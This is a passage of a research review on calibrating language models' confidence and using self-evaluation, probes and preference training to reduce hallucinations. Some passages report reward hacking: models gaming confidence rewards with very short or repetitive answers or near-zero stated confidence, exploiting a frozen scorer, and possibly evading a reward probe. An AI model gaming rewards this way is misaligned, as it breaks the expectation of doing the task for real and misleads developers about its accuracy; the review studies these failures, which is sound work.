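Training on graded answers can make a model's confidence estimates more accurate. Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.86. With no further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. It was often poorly calibrated on these four tasks, and mostly underconfident. When they added the other three tasks to the training set but still left out the school mathematics problems, the score on those problems rose to 0.75.

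Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to judge a question and answer together. They used the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets, and each answer was graded right or wrong. They compared a probe on the unchanged model with LoRA, which adds a small set of parameters so that the model's internal features can adapt to the task. In the best version, the LoRA-trained model read the question and answer and chose between two tokens, one for "no" and one for "yes".

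About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the untrained methods, and the benefit of more data shrank after about 5,000. Of the untrained methods, agreement among ten samples was well calibrated but separated right from wrong answers poorly, while stated percentages separated them better but were badly calibrated. Training also needed a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. Without the penalty, the average calibration error was 30% rather than 11%, although the AUROC hardly changed (0.70 without it and 0.72 with it). Even with the penalty, the trained model ranked a wrong answer above a right one more than a quarter of the time.

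Kapoor and colleagues tested the trained models on several kinds of unfamiliar question:

- The training data contained almost nothing from the social sciences, but the confidence estimates were about as good there as in other subjects.
- Models trained on open questions also judged multiple-choice answers well. The reverse was harder, and the probe failed at it, but the LoRA version still did better than a probe trained on open questions.
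- On questions with no known answer, the trained models gave lower confidence than untrained ones.

These results are encouraging, but all the tests involve judging an answer to a fairly short question. They provide little evidence of how well a model can judge the claims in a biography.

It is also unclear how much of this is self-knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training set with other, incorrect ones and kept the original grades, so the model could learn only which questions tended to be answered wrongly. It still matched the probe, though it did clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. Mistral 7B was also better at judging Llama-2 7B's answers than Llama-2 7B was. Much of the skill thus seems to be a general ability to judge which questions are hard and which answers are plausible. However, Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage for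 self-prediction when they compared two equally capable models with different pretraining data. In practice, developers can use a stronger model to grade a weaker one, including one whose internals are hidden.

Reinforcement learning offers another way to train confidence, but the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore had the model write a confidence q after its answer and rewarded it with

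reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 1, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of only 0.20. Understating does not pay either, since stating 0.5 gives an average of 0.35. For any chance p of being right, the algebra simplifies to

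average reward = p(1 − (q − 1)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is a penalty that disappears only when q equals p. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so it also rewards the model for giving its best answer.

Without the c at the front, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Even with the c, some proper scoring rules can still favor a deliberately wrong answer. One is the logarithmic score, which adds the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For the model above, an honest 0.6 would earn an average reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

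They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that uncertainty would often be justified. The right-hand columns show averages over six other tests, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error |
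|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| the same, with a second model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the other tests, rewarding only correctness made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the original error, to 0.21. That is still large, and the second model nearly matched it. The RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. Its advantage over the second model is clearer in AUROC (0.68 compared with 0.58), and it also avoids the need to run two models.

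Part of the gain came from having the model write about its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip this step, the calibration error rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. Adding the step to the model trained only for correctness barely helped, so the reward matters more than the reflection. In a version trained on mathematics, a short round of SFT before RLCR improved calibration on other subjects but may have reduced accuracy there, which fell from 51% to 44%.

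Training can also base the reward on agreement among a model's sampled answers, which avoids the need for numerical confidence. An and Xu reward a model for writing "sure" when at least five of its ten answers share a meaning, and "unsure" when fewer do. A model could earn this reward by repeating one wrong answer and writing "sure", so they added a separate reward for being correct. SK-Tuning, a related method, trains the model's true-or-false judgement directly.

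### What ordinary fine-tuning does to confidence

Most fine-tuning does not target a model's confidence, but it can still change it. In theory, SFT should do less harm than the alternatives. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and B the rest. SFT penalises the model more when it gave a training answer a lower probability, and the average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. A reward for correct answers is highest when the model always chooses A, so training on it pushes that probability towards 100%. DPO has a similar effect, since its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens.

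Xie, Liu and Yao tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct in *Know When You're Wrong* (March 2026). They trained three copies for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. The seven tasks were yes-or-no reading questions, news classification, two tests of common sense, school mathematics, and trivia with and without supporting documents. For the first four, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. For the other three, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

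| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to the reading questions into ten groups by confidence. In the second-lowest group, the original model was almost exactly 100% confident but right 65% of the time. After SFT, the confidence in that group was 76% and the accuracy 75%. This closer match makes it possible to set a useful confidence threshold. When a system searched for documents only if confidence fell below the threshold, the SFT model achieved 95% of the possible gain in trivia accuracy with 58% of the searches. The original model searched on about 25% to 31% of questions at almost any threshold, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1.

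Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degraded confidence, but their results support only a weaker claim. Calibration error fell under both methods, probably because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the poor calibration. It does show that SFT can repair a badly calibrated model and that more reinforcement learning does not. The comparison also favoured SFT in two ways. The test questions came from the same tasks as the SFT training data, which included graded examples of self-evaluation. For mathematics and trivia, the rejected answers in the DPO pairs were empty, so those pairs taught the model to prefer any answer to an empty one rather than a right answer to a wrong one.

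Better evidence of damage comes from following models through their original training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the six pretrained models with their released chat versions. Calibration error on exam questions rose in all six, by an average of 0.16, and the chat prompt format accounted for only 0.03 of that. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows two families of open models from pretraining through SFT to DPO, and follows one of them through reinforcement learning as well. The later stages multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7. However, the models' developers used different data at each stage, which may explain part of the increase.

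SFT also helps in some cases but not in others. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), it cut calibration error to about 7% on common-sense questions and 4% on content moderation, and the improvement extended to unfamiliar data. GRPO did little for calibration but was about 3% more accurate. The SFT model only had to output the correct option, so its training loss directly measured the probability of being right. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT on general instructions can make calibration worse. Most of the words in such data have no bearing on whether a factual claim is correct. Label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than fully certain about each word, reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy.

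Some of the damage from reinforcement learning is also superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly overconfident, but that raising its temperature to 2.5, which flattens its probabilities, largely fixed the problem on three tests. For a yes-or-no judgement, raising the temperature changes the calibration but not the ranking of answers, so it would not undo the fall in AUROC that Xie and colleagues measured after DPO.

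The effect can even depend on when confidence is measured. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with SFT and with reinforcement learning, and measured confidence by how sharply each model's probabilities favoured a few tokens. Before the reinforcement-learning model began to reason, its confidence had an average AUROC of 0.32, meaning that it was usually more confident on the problems it would fail. The original model scored 0.59. A similar measure became helpful once the reinforcement-learning model had finished reasoning. Keeping only the most confident tenth of its solutions and taking a vote among them raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, whereas the same filter lowered the SFT model's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%.

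### Is there one signal for truth?

A probe would be far more useful if it could be trained on one subject and work on all of them, which would be possible if models represented truth the same way everywhere. A linear probe treats a model's activations as points in a space with thousands of dimensions and looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that directions found with one set of statements also work on quite different sets.

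Later checks support part of this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with classifiers given only the wording of the statements. In Llama-2 13B and 70B, a probe trained on number comparisons was 97% accurate on Spanish translations, while a classifier using the wording alone was 49% accurate, so the probe must have used more than vocabulary. In *Social Priors* (2026), a direction fitted once on Qwen3-32B separated true from false statements in 15 models with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, and fine-tuning did not weaken it.

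But small changes to the statements can make a probe fail. When Marks and Tegmark trained one only on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on "smaller than", its accuracy was 7% in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar reversal in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on them from the fourth layer onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it misclassified nearly all negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Probes trained on simple facts also did poorly on statements that required counting or several steps of arithmetic.

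Orgad and colleagues ran the broadest test on models' own answers, with four models and ten datasets. Most probes did better than chance on datasets they had not seen, but the lowest token probability in the answer, which needs no training, usually did as well or better. Probes beat it mainly when the training and test tasks called for similar skills, for example when both required recalling facts or both tested common sense. The researchers concluded that models have several separate signals of truth rather than one general signal. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA alone scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on science questions, common sense and fact-checking. Training on several datasets raised this by 23 to 42 points in the instruction-tuned models, but by at most 5 in older GPT-2 models.

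That improvement suggests a way to reconcile the findings. A probe trained on one dataset can pick any direction that separates its examples, including one that tracks a feature specific to that dataset, so its failure elsewhere does not prove that no general direction exists. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics). Probes trained on any one kind worked on the others. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, or when it had been told to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all of these cases together did well on each. Ying and colleagues argue that general and specialised directions coexist.

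For hallucination, the distinction between judging a statement and judging one's own answer matters more. Most of the evidence for a general direction comes from statements that researchers wrote, often about facts the model knew well, such as which country a city is in. A hallucination usually concerns a fact the model does not know, so its activations may not indicate whether the answer is correct. Orgad's experiments are closer to this case and gave weaker transfer. A developer who wants to use a probe to flag answers or filter training data should therefore train it on several kinds of question and check that it outperforms the model's token probabilities.

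Finding the signal does not necessarily make it possible to correct the answer. In *Detection Without Correction*, pushing activations along a probe's direction during generation did not correct hallucinations in any of the seven models. In Ying's experiments, pushing along the general truth direction slightly lowered performance, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers.

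## How does a model's judgement of its own answers become a training signal?

Instead of steering a model while it writes, developers can let it finish several answers, estimate which are the most accurate, and train it to write more like those. For a long answer such as a biography, this takes five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
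2. A program or another model splits each answer into atomic claims.
3. The model, or an outside source such as Wikipedia, gives each claim a score.
4. The average score of its claims gives each answer a rank.
5. Training, usually with DPO, makes the higher-ranked answers more likely relative to the lower-ranked ones.

If the model scores its own answers, the developer needs only a list of prompts. But a model that is confident in a wrong answer will give it a high score, and training will reinforce the mistake.

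### Scoring a biography by confidence

*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) applied these steps to Llama-1 7B and Llama-2 7B, using 463 well-known people and 295 common medical conditions. Llama-1 wrote ten short biographies of each person and six answers to each of six questions about every condition. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 288 people in the training set supplied up to 12,960 preference pairs. The 150 conditions in the training set supplied up to 13,500.

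GPT-3.5 first extracted the atomic claims from each answer to be scored and turned each claim into a question. The question had to specify the kind of answer required. For the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" would also allow "basketball", so the model could appear uncertain even if it consistently answered "cello" when asked which instrument he plays. Llama-1 then answered each question 20 times, and a program grouped the matching answers.

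Suppose that 70% of the answers to "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?" are 1955 and 30% are 1953. If the model is well calibrated, 1955 has a 70% chance of being right and 1953 has a 30% chance. An answer drawn at random is then correct with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Tian and colleagues call this the expected confidence. They also tried the maximum confidence, which is the share of the most common answer (here 0.7), and got similar results.

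Each score measures how well the model knows the answer to a question, so a biography gets the same score for that claim whether it puts the birth in 1953 or 1955. Training on either score therefore teaches the model more about which subjects to bring up than about which answers to give.

For comparison, they also ranked the same answers by FActScore, using a fine-tuned Llama-1 7B to check each claim against Wikipedia. This check does distinguish 1953 from 1955. The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per answer, using maximum confidence as the confidence score.

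| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B, SFT only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-1 7B, DPO ranked by confidence | 9.7 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama-1 7B, DPO ranked by Wikipedia | 14.5 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama-2 7B, SFT only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama-2 7B, DPO ranked by confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
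| Llama-2 7B, DPO ranked by Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

For Llama-2, ranking by confidence removed 46% of the wrong claims from biographies and 15% from medical answers, while ranking by agreement with Wikipedia removed 57% and 52%. Confidence ranking also removed some correct claims from the biographies, 13% for Llama-2 and 28% for Llama-1. This loss would be expected if the training leads a model to avoid subjects on which its confidence is low. Some errors remained. For example, the confidence-trained Llama-1 gave 2012 as the year of Greta Gerwig's film *Lady Bird*, which came out in 2017.

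The best-known figure from this work is for Wikipedia ranking, which gave a 53% lower error rate in biographies than Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat version of the model. In the detailed results, the reduction is 47% by error rate or 56% by number of errors. Human checkers confirmed that Wikipedia ranking worked, finding 58% of claims accurate after SFT and 85% after DPO in a sample of 25 biographies from each Llama-1 model. They did not check the models trained on confidence.

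Llama-1 supplied the confidence scores in every experiment, so Llama-2 learned from another model's judgement. The gains shrank when training started from Llama-2-Chat. Confidence ranking raised the share of correct claims from 77.4% to 79.5% in biographies and from 61.9% to 62.7% in medical answers. The number of incorrect claims in medical answers rose slightly.

### Training the judge first

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) scored each claim with P(True) instead of counting repeated answers. They used the same two models. Both models tended to be overconfident, so the researchers first trained the models' judgement with SK-Tuning (self-knowledge tuning).

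The training data came from 49,862 questions based on Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-bench, a collection of tasks meant to be hard for language models. The model answered each question 30 times, which gave about 2.5 million examples. A smaller model marked an answer as right if it meant the same as the reference answer. The model being trained then had to give a verdict on each answer, "A" for true or "B" for false. The loss for one example is

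loss = −log σ(log P(correct verdict) − log P(incorrect verdict))

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the model gives 80% to the correct verdict and 20% to the other, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. If it gives only 20% to the correct verdict, the loss is 1.61. When the two verdicts share all the probability, this is the logarithmic score, which rewards honest estimates. Its weakness in reinforcement learning does not arise here because the answers are fixed.

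With SK-Tuning, the verdicts depend on reference answers, so the method is less self-contained than its name suggests. But the developer does not need reference answers for the subjects the model will later write about.

Zhang and colleagues had the model write 30 biographies of each of 50 people for training. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and wrote a question for each, and the SK-tuned copy of the model estimated P(True) for every claim. For Llama-2, they ranked each person's biographies by P(True), paired each one in the top half with each one in the bottom half, and labelled the higher-ranked one as preferred. They then trained the model with DPO on these pairs, of which there were up to 225 per person.

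GPT-3.5 did not judge whether the claims were true, but the method still needed this stronger model to read the text. It seems to have done so accurately. The researchers checked 208 of its claims by hand and found eight that were ambiguous and none that misstated the biography. GPT-4 also wrote the sample biographies in the prompt.

They tested short answers on TruthfulQA, splitting its questions into 41 for training, 41 for development and 735 for testing. They did not use the benchmark's reference answers in training. The table shows the results for Llama-2 7B.

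| Signal used for DPO | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, written answers both true and informative | FActScore, biographies | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 28.9% | 39.0% | 40.5 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| agreement among repeated answers | not reported | not reported | 42.7 | 12.6 | 16.2 |
| P(True) | 43.2% | 41.1% | 42.7 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| P(True) after SK-Tuning | 44.1% | 53.4% | 46.5 | 12.1 | 14.4 |

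SK-Tuning clearly improved the written answers. In multiple choice, the SK-tuned judge scored 44.0% on the full benchmark before any DPO, so DPO only transferred an ability the judge already had. In Llama-2's biographies, the share of correct claims rose, but so did the number of wrong ones, because the text grew longer. With Llama-1, wrong claims fell from 16.9 to 13.5 per biography.

The second row is Zhang and colleagues' reproduction of Tian's method. It did much worse than in the original study, and they suggest that the small number of training prompts is the reason. Their comparison therefore favours SK-Tuning when prompts are scarce but does not show which method is better with more data.

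### Feedback on single claims and sentences

In both studies, DPO used answers and scores from before training, which become less representative of the model as it changes. It also compared whole biographies, so the training signal did not identify which claims were wrong.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, used reinforcement learning to avoid both problems. Their method, RLFH, has the model answer a question, split its answer into claims, and compare each claim with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The model labels each claim correct, wrong or vague (meaning the passages do not settle it) and rates how informative the claim is. A program then assigns a reward at the point in the answer where the claim ends.

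In the version for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a correct claim earns 0.45, a vague one costs 1.0 and a wrong one costs 1.7, each multiplied by a weight for informativeness. If the passages settle the claim and p is its chance of being right, stating it pays only when

0.45 × p > 1.7 × (1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 79%. A separate bonus for informative sentences lowers this threshold, so that the model does not protect itself by saying very little.

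Wen and colleagues trained models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on others from the same dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's share of correct claims rose from 65.2% to 71.4%, and it made more correct claims per answer. Qwen's share rose only from 63.4% to 65.1%, and it made fewer correct claims as well as fewer incorrect ones.

Feedback on each claim worked better than feedback on whole answers. Llama's average over three tests was 63.9% before training, 64.7% with one reward per answer, 66.9% with one per sentence and 68.6% with one per claim. The choice of judge mattered less. The average was 67.5% with a frozen copy of the original Llama as judge and 67.9% with a frozen Qwen. This kind of self-evaluation is easier than P(True), because the judge compares a claim with a passage and does not have to rely on what it learned in training to decide whether the claim is true.

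GenDiE, a system for faithfulness, also scores parts of an answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from supplied passages. The model scores each sentence by how probable it finds the words, given the question, the passages and the sentences before. A familiar sentence could score well even if no passage supports it, so the first round of training pairs sentences from reference answers with sentences the model wrote without seeing the passages. For each pair, training maximises

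log P(better) + 0.5 × log σ(log odds(better) − log odds(worse))

where P is the sentence's probability averaged over its tokens and the odds are P / (1 − P). The first term is ordinary SFT on the better sentence, and the second widens the gap between the two.

In two further rounds, the model writes three candidates for each next sentence, producing a tree of possible answers. A program picks the branch that best matches the reference answer. Each sentence on that branch is then paired with an alternative that the model scored lower. The model no longer imitates the reference answers, but they still determine which branch it learns from.

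On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, an automatic measure of faithfulness rose from 65.3 with SFT to 73.9 with GenDiE. It reached 84.9 when the model also used its scores to choose between sentences while answering. When Li and colleagues scored whole answers instead of sentences, faithfulness declined over the training rounds and ended at 64.5. When asked when Apple made the first iPhone, the model trained this way added that the phone was "a game-changer", a claim that was not in the passages.

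The model's own scores were nearly as useful as an outside scorer's. After the second round, faithfulness was 73.1 with self-scoring and 73.8 when a separate model chose the pairs. *REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach to a similar repeated procedure. It uses a separate faithfulness model for scoring and ends a series of rounds when the trained model stops improving.

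### Probes as the reward

Searching for evidence on every claim takes a lot of resources in reinforcement learning, because the model writes new answers throughout training. A probe needs far fewer. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used probes to train Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT.

Their probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, which found the claims in Gemma's long answers and marked each one as supported or hallucinated. One probe locates claims and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma is prompted separately to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and Gemma is rewarded for high scores, provided that the text is also readable and on topic.

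The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it depends on running the probes while the model answers. Prasad and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- 10 points come from the trained model hallucinating less in its first attempt.
- 35 points come from inserting the corrections and retractions while the answer is still in progress, which reduces hallucinations in the rest of it.
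- 13 points come from the claims that the model successfully corrects or retracts.

The original Gemma already had about 30% fewer hallucinations with the same detection probes and its own untrained corrections inserted into the text. The 10% figure is therefore the relevant one for a developer who wants a model that works without probes. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not reduce hallucinations by saying less.

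The case for probes as a cheap reward is stronger. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000. The probes also detected information that Gemma could not express in words. Using the probes to select the best of 256 attempts to fix a hallucination succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10.

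A model trained against a probe may learn to make errors the probe doesn't detect. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could influence the reward only through what it wrote, not by changing its activations. After training, the reward probes worked about equally well on either model's activations, so there was no sign of evasion in 360 steps. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also uses a frozen scorer, with a reward based on attention. A remaining weakness of the Gemma study is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final results. The researchers audited some labels by hand, but a consistent mistake by Gemini could affect both.

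### What if the model is confidently wrong?

The objection is that this method is circular. If the model had wrongly answered 1953 on 95% of its tries at Yo-Yo Ma's birth year, the expected confidence would be 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. That is far higher than the 0.58 when it half knew the year, so training would favour biographies that mention the birth year, even though the model would nearly always get it wrong.

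*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in its most likely response and in 15 random samples. Scoring by agreement can help only with questions the model answers inconsistently, where it has learned something relevant but does not always use it.

Training a model on its own judgement can make it less truthful, as happened on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Before SK-Tuning, Llama-2's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.51 there, so it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. DPO based on that judgement raised the share of false answers from 49.6% to 55.5%. Two other signals, which favoured answers that agreed with most of the model's other attempts, raised it by about as much. Much of the increase came from fewer replies like "I have no comment", which the benchmark counts as truthful. After SK-Tuning,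 the AUROC was still only 0.59, but the share of false answers fell to 44.9%. Llama-1, which initially gave false answers 70% of the time, improved with all four signals.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 100 wrong answers that remained after training with the SK-tuned judge. In some, the model repeated superstitions, such as that a black cat brings bad luck. In others, it accepted a false premise, such as that Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper had confirmed a link between a vaccine and autism. Self-evaluation is unlikely to remove such errors, because the judge learned from the same text as the model that wrote the answers.

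Even when a model has no misconceptions about a fact, checking it from memory may be no easier than recalling it. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measures how much a model's accuracy improves when it selects among its own answers. On trivia questions, the gain was below 1 percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, and sometimes negative. On Sudoku, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check, the 72-billion-parameter model gained 17 points from a starting accuracy of 9%. Zhang and colleagues were more hopeful about checking facts, but they tested multiple-choice questions, which include the right answer among the options, and their best judge was trained on reference answers.

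Repeated training on a bad signal can cause a collapse. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where researchers reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. This works surprisingly well at first. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers tend to differ. If three of ten answers share one mistake and the other seven are wrong in different ways, the three are wrongly rewarded, but the seven correctly get no reward.

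That protection disappears as the model's answers become more uniform. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on true answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones removed. When the model trained on all the majority answers, its performance improved and then collapsed, and those answers had been getting less accurate before the collapse. Removing the wrong ones kept training stable, which is good evidence that the model's confident errors caused the collapse. In the worst case the review describes, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising.

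A model can also learn to satisfy a confidence reward without becoming more accurate. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that rewarding the probability of the whole answer leads to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token leads to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), a model trained only on a calibration reward learned to state a confidence of 0.003 and ask for more context. Rewarding correctness as well fixed this, as it did in RLCR.

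The factuality methods have mostly avoided such collapses, probably because none of them trained for many rounds on the model's confidence alone. Tian and Zhang scored one fixed set of answers, so errors could not be reinforced from round to round. The other methods also used outside information, from Wikipedia in RLFH, reference answers in GenDiE and Gemini's labels in the Gemma study. Wen and colleagues warn, however, that a model that approves its own errors could keep reinforcing them if nobody else checks them.

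A model's confidence can show milder damage sooner. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), a model repeatedly answered the same 3,000 questions and trained on its answers. Its overall confidence changed far more than its knowledge. Self-training does not have to make a model more confident, because a fair sample of its answers already matches its probabilities, so training on that sample has no effect on average. Keeping only the answers the model was confident about made its overconfidence worse, although the researchers ran that test only once. Rescaling can correct overall confidence, but a developer would not notice the problem from accuracy scores.

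Freezing the scorer does not reliably prevent a model from exploiting a reward based on its own certainty. *Checking the Checkers* cites one comparison in which the model learned to exploit a frozen scorer after about 100 steps, while training with a scorer that changed with the model remained stable for 150. In longer runs elsewhere, training with a changing scorer also collapsed. Other stabilising techniques that use no outside information delayed the collapse but could not correct a majority that was consistently wrong.

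A modest amount of outside information can prevent collapse. In one study in the review, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems was enough when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. Which claims a developer checks may therefore matter as much as how many. An outside check can also help when it is quite unreliable, provided that training doesn't treat its verdicts as final. In another study, only 25% to 39% of the answers that an automated checker approved were correct. Using its verdicts to adjust the weight of each vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, while discarding every answer it rejected made the results worse.

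## What does a model learn from wrong answers set beside right ones?

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra a probability of 50% and Sydney 40%. SFT on the right answer penalises the model by −log 0.5, or 0.69. The penalty would be the same if the model had spread the other 50% over a thousand words and almost never answered Sydney. Training on this example makes Sydney less likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1. The example doesn't mark Sydney as a mistake or show that a country's largest city is often not its capital, which might have helped the model with Turkey or Canada.

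*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B on 500 TruthfulQA questions before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on factually correct answers. In the multiple-choice version, the model picked the true answer 50.0% of the time before SFT and 39.3% after, although its written answers came closer to the wording of the reference answers. The model had learned to write like the references but not to prefer true statements to false ones.

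Contrastive supervision includes wrong answers in the loss alongside right ones. How much this helps depends on the loss formula, where the wrong answers come from, and whether the labels are correct.

### What DPO rewards

For one preference pair, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (r(right) − r(wrong)))

where r is the log-ratio of an answer:

r(answer) = log(P(answer) / P₀(answer))

P is the answer's probability under the model in training, and P₀ is its probability under a frozen copy made before DPO. The log-ratio is 0 if the probability hasn't changed and positive if the answer has become more likely. The constant β, commonly 0.1, sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

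| | r(right) | r(wrong) | β × difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Right answer rises, wrong answer falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both fall | −3 | −8 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

In the second row, the right answer is about seven times as likely as before, and the wrong one is a twentieth as likely. In the third row, the right answer is a twentieth as likely as before, and the wrong one is about a three-thousandth as likely. The loss is the same in both rows because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.

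Lowering the probability of the wrong answer is also an easier way to widen the gap than raising the probability of the right one. A right answer that starts at 10% can become at most ten times as likely, so its log-ratio can't exceed 2.3, while the log-ratio of a wrong answer has no lower limit.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the outcome in the third row, where the preferred answer becomes less likely while the loss keeps falling. This is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on test data, so it is not confined to the training pairs. In the image models of *ACPO* (2026), the preferred answer's probability rose briefly at the start of training and then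 fell steadily.

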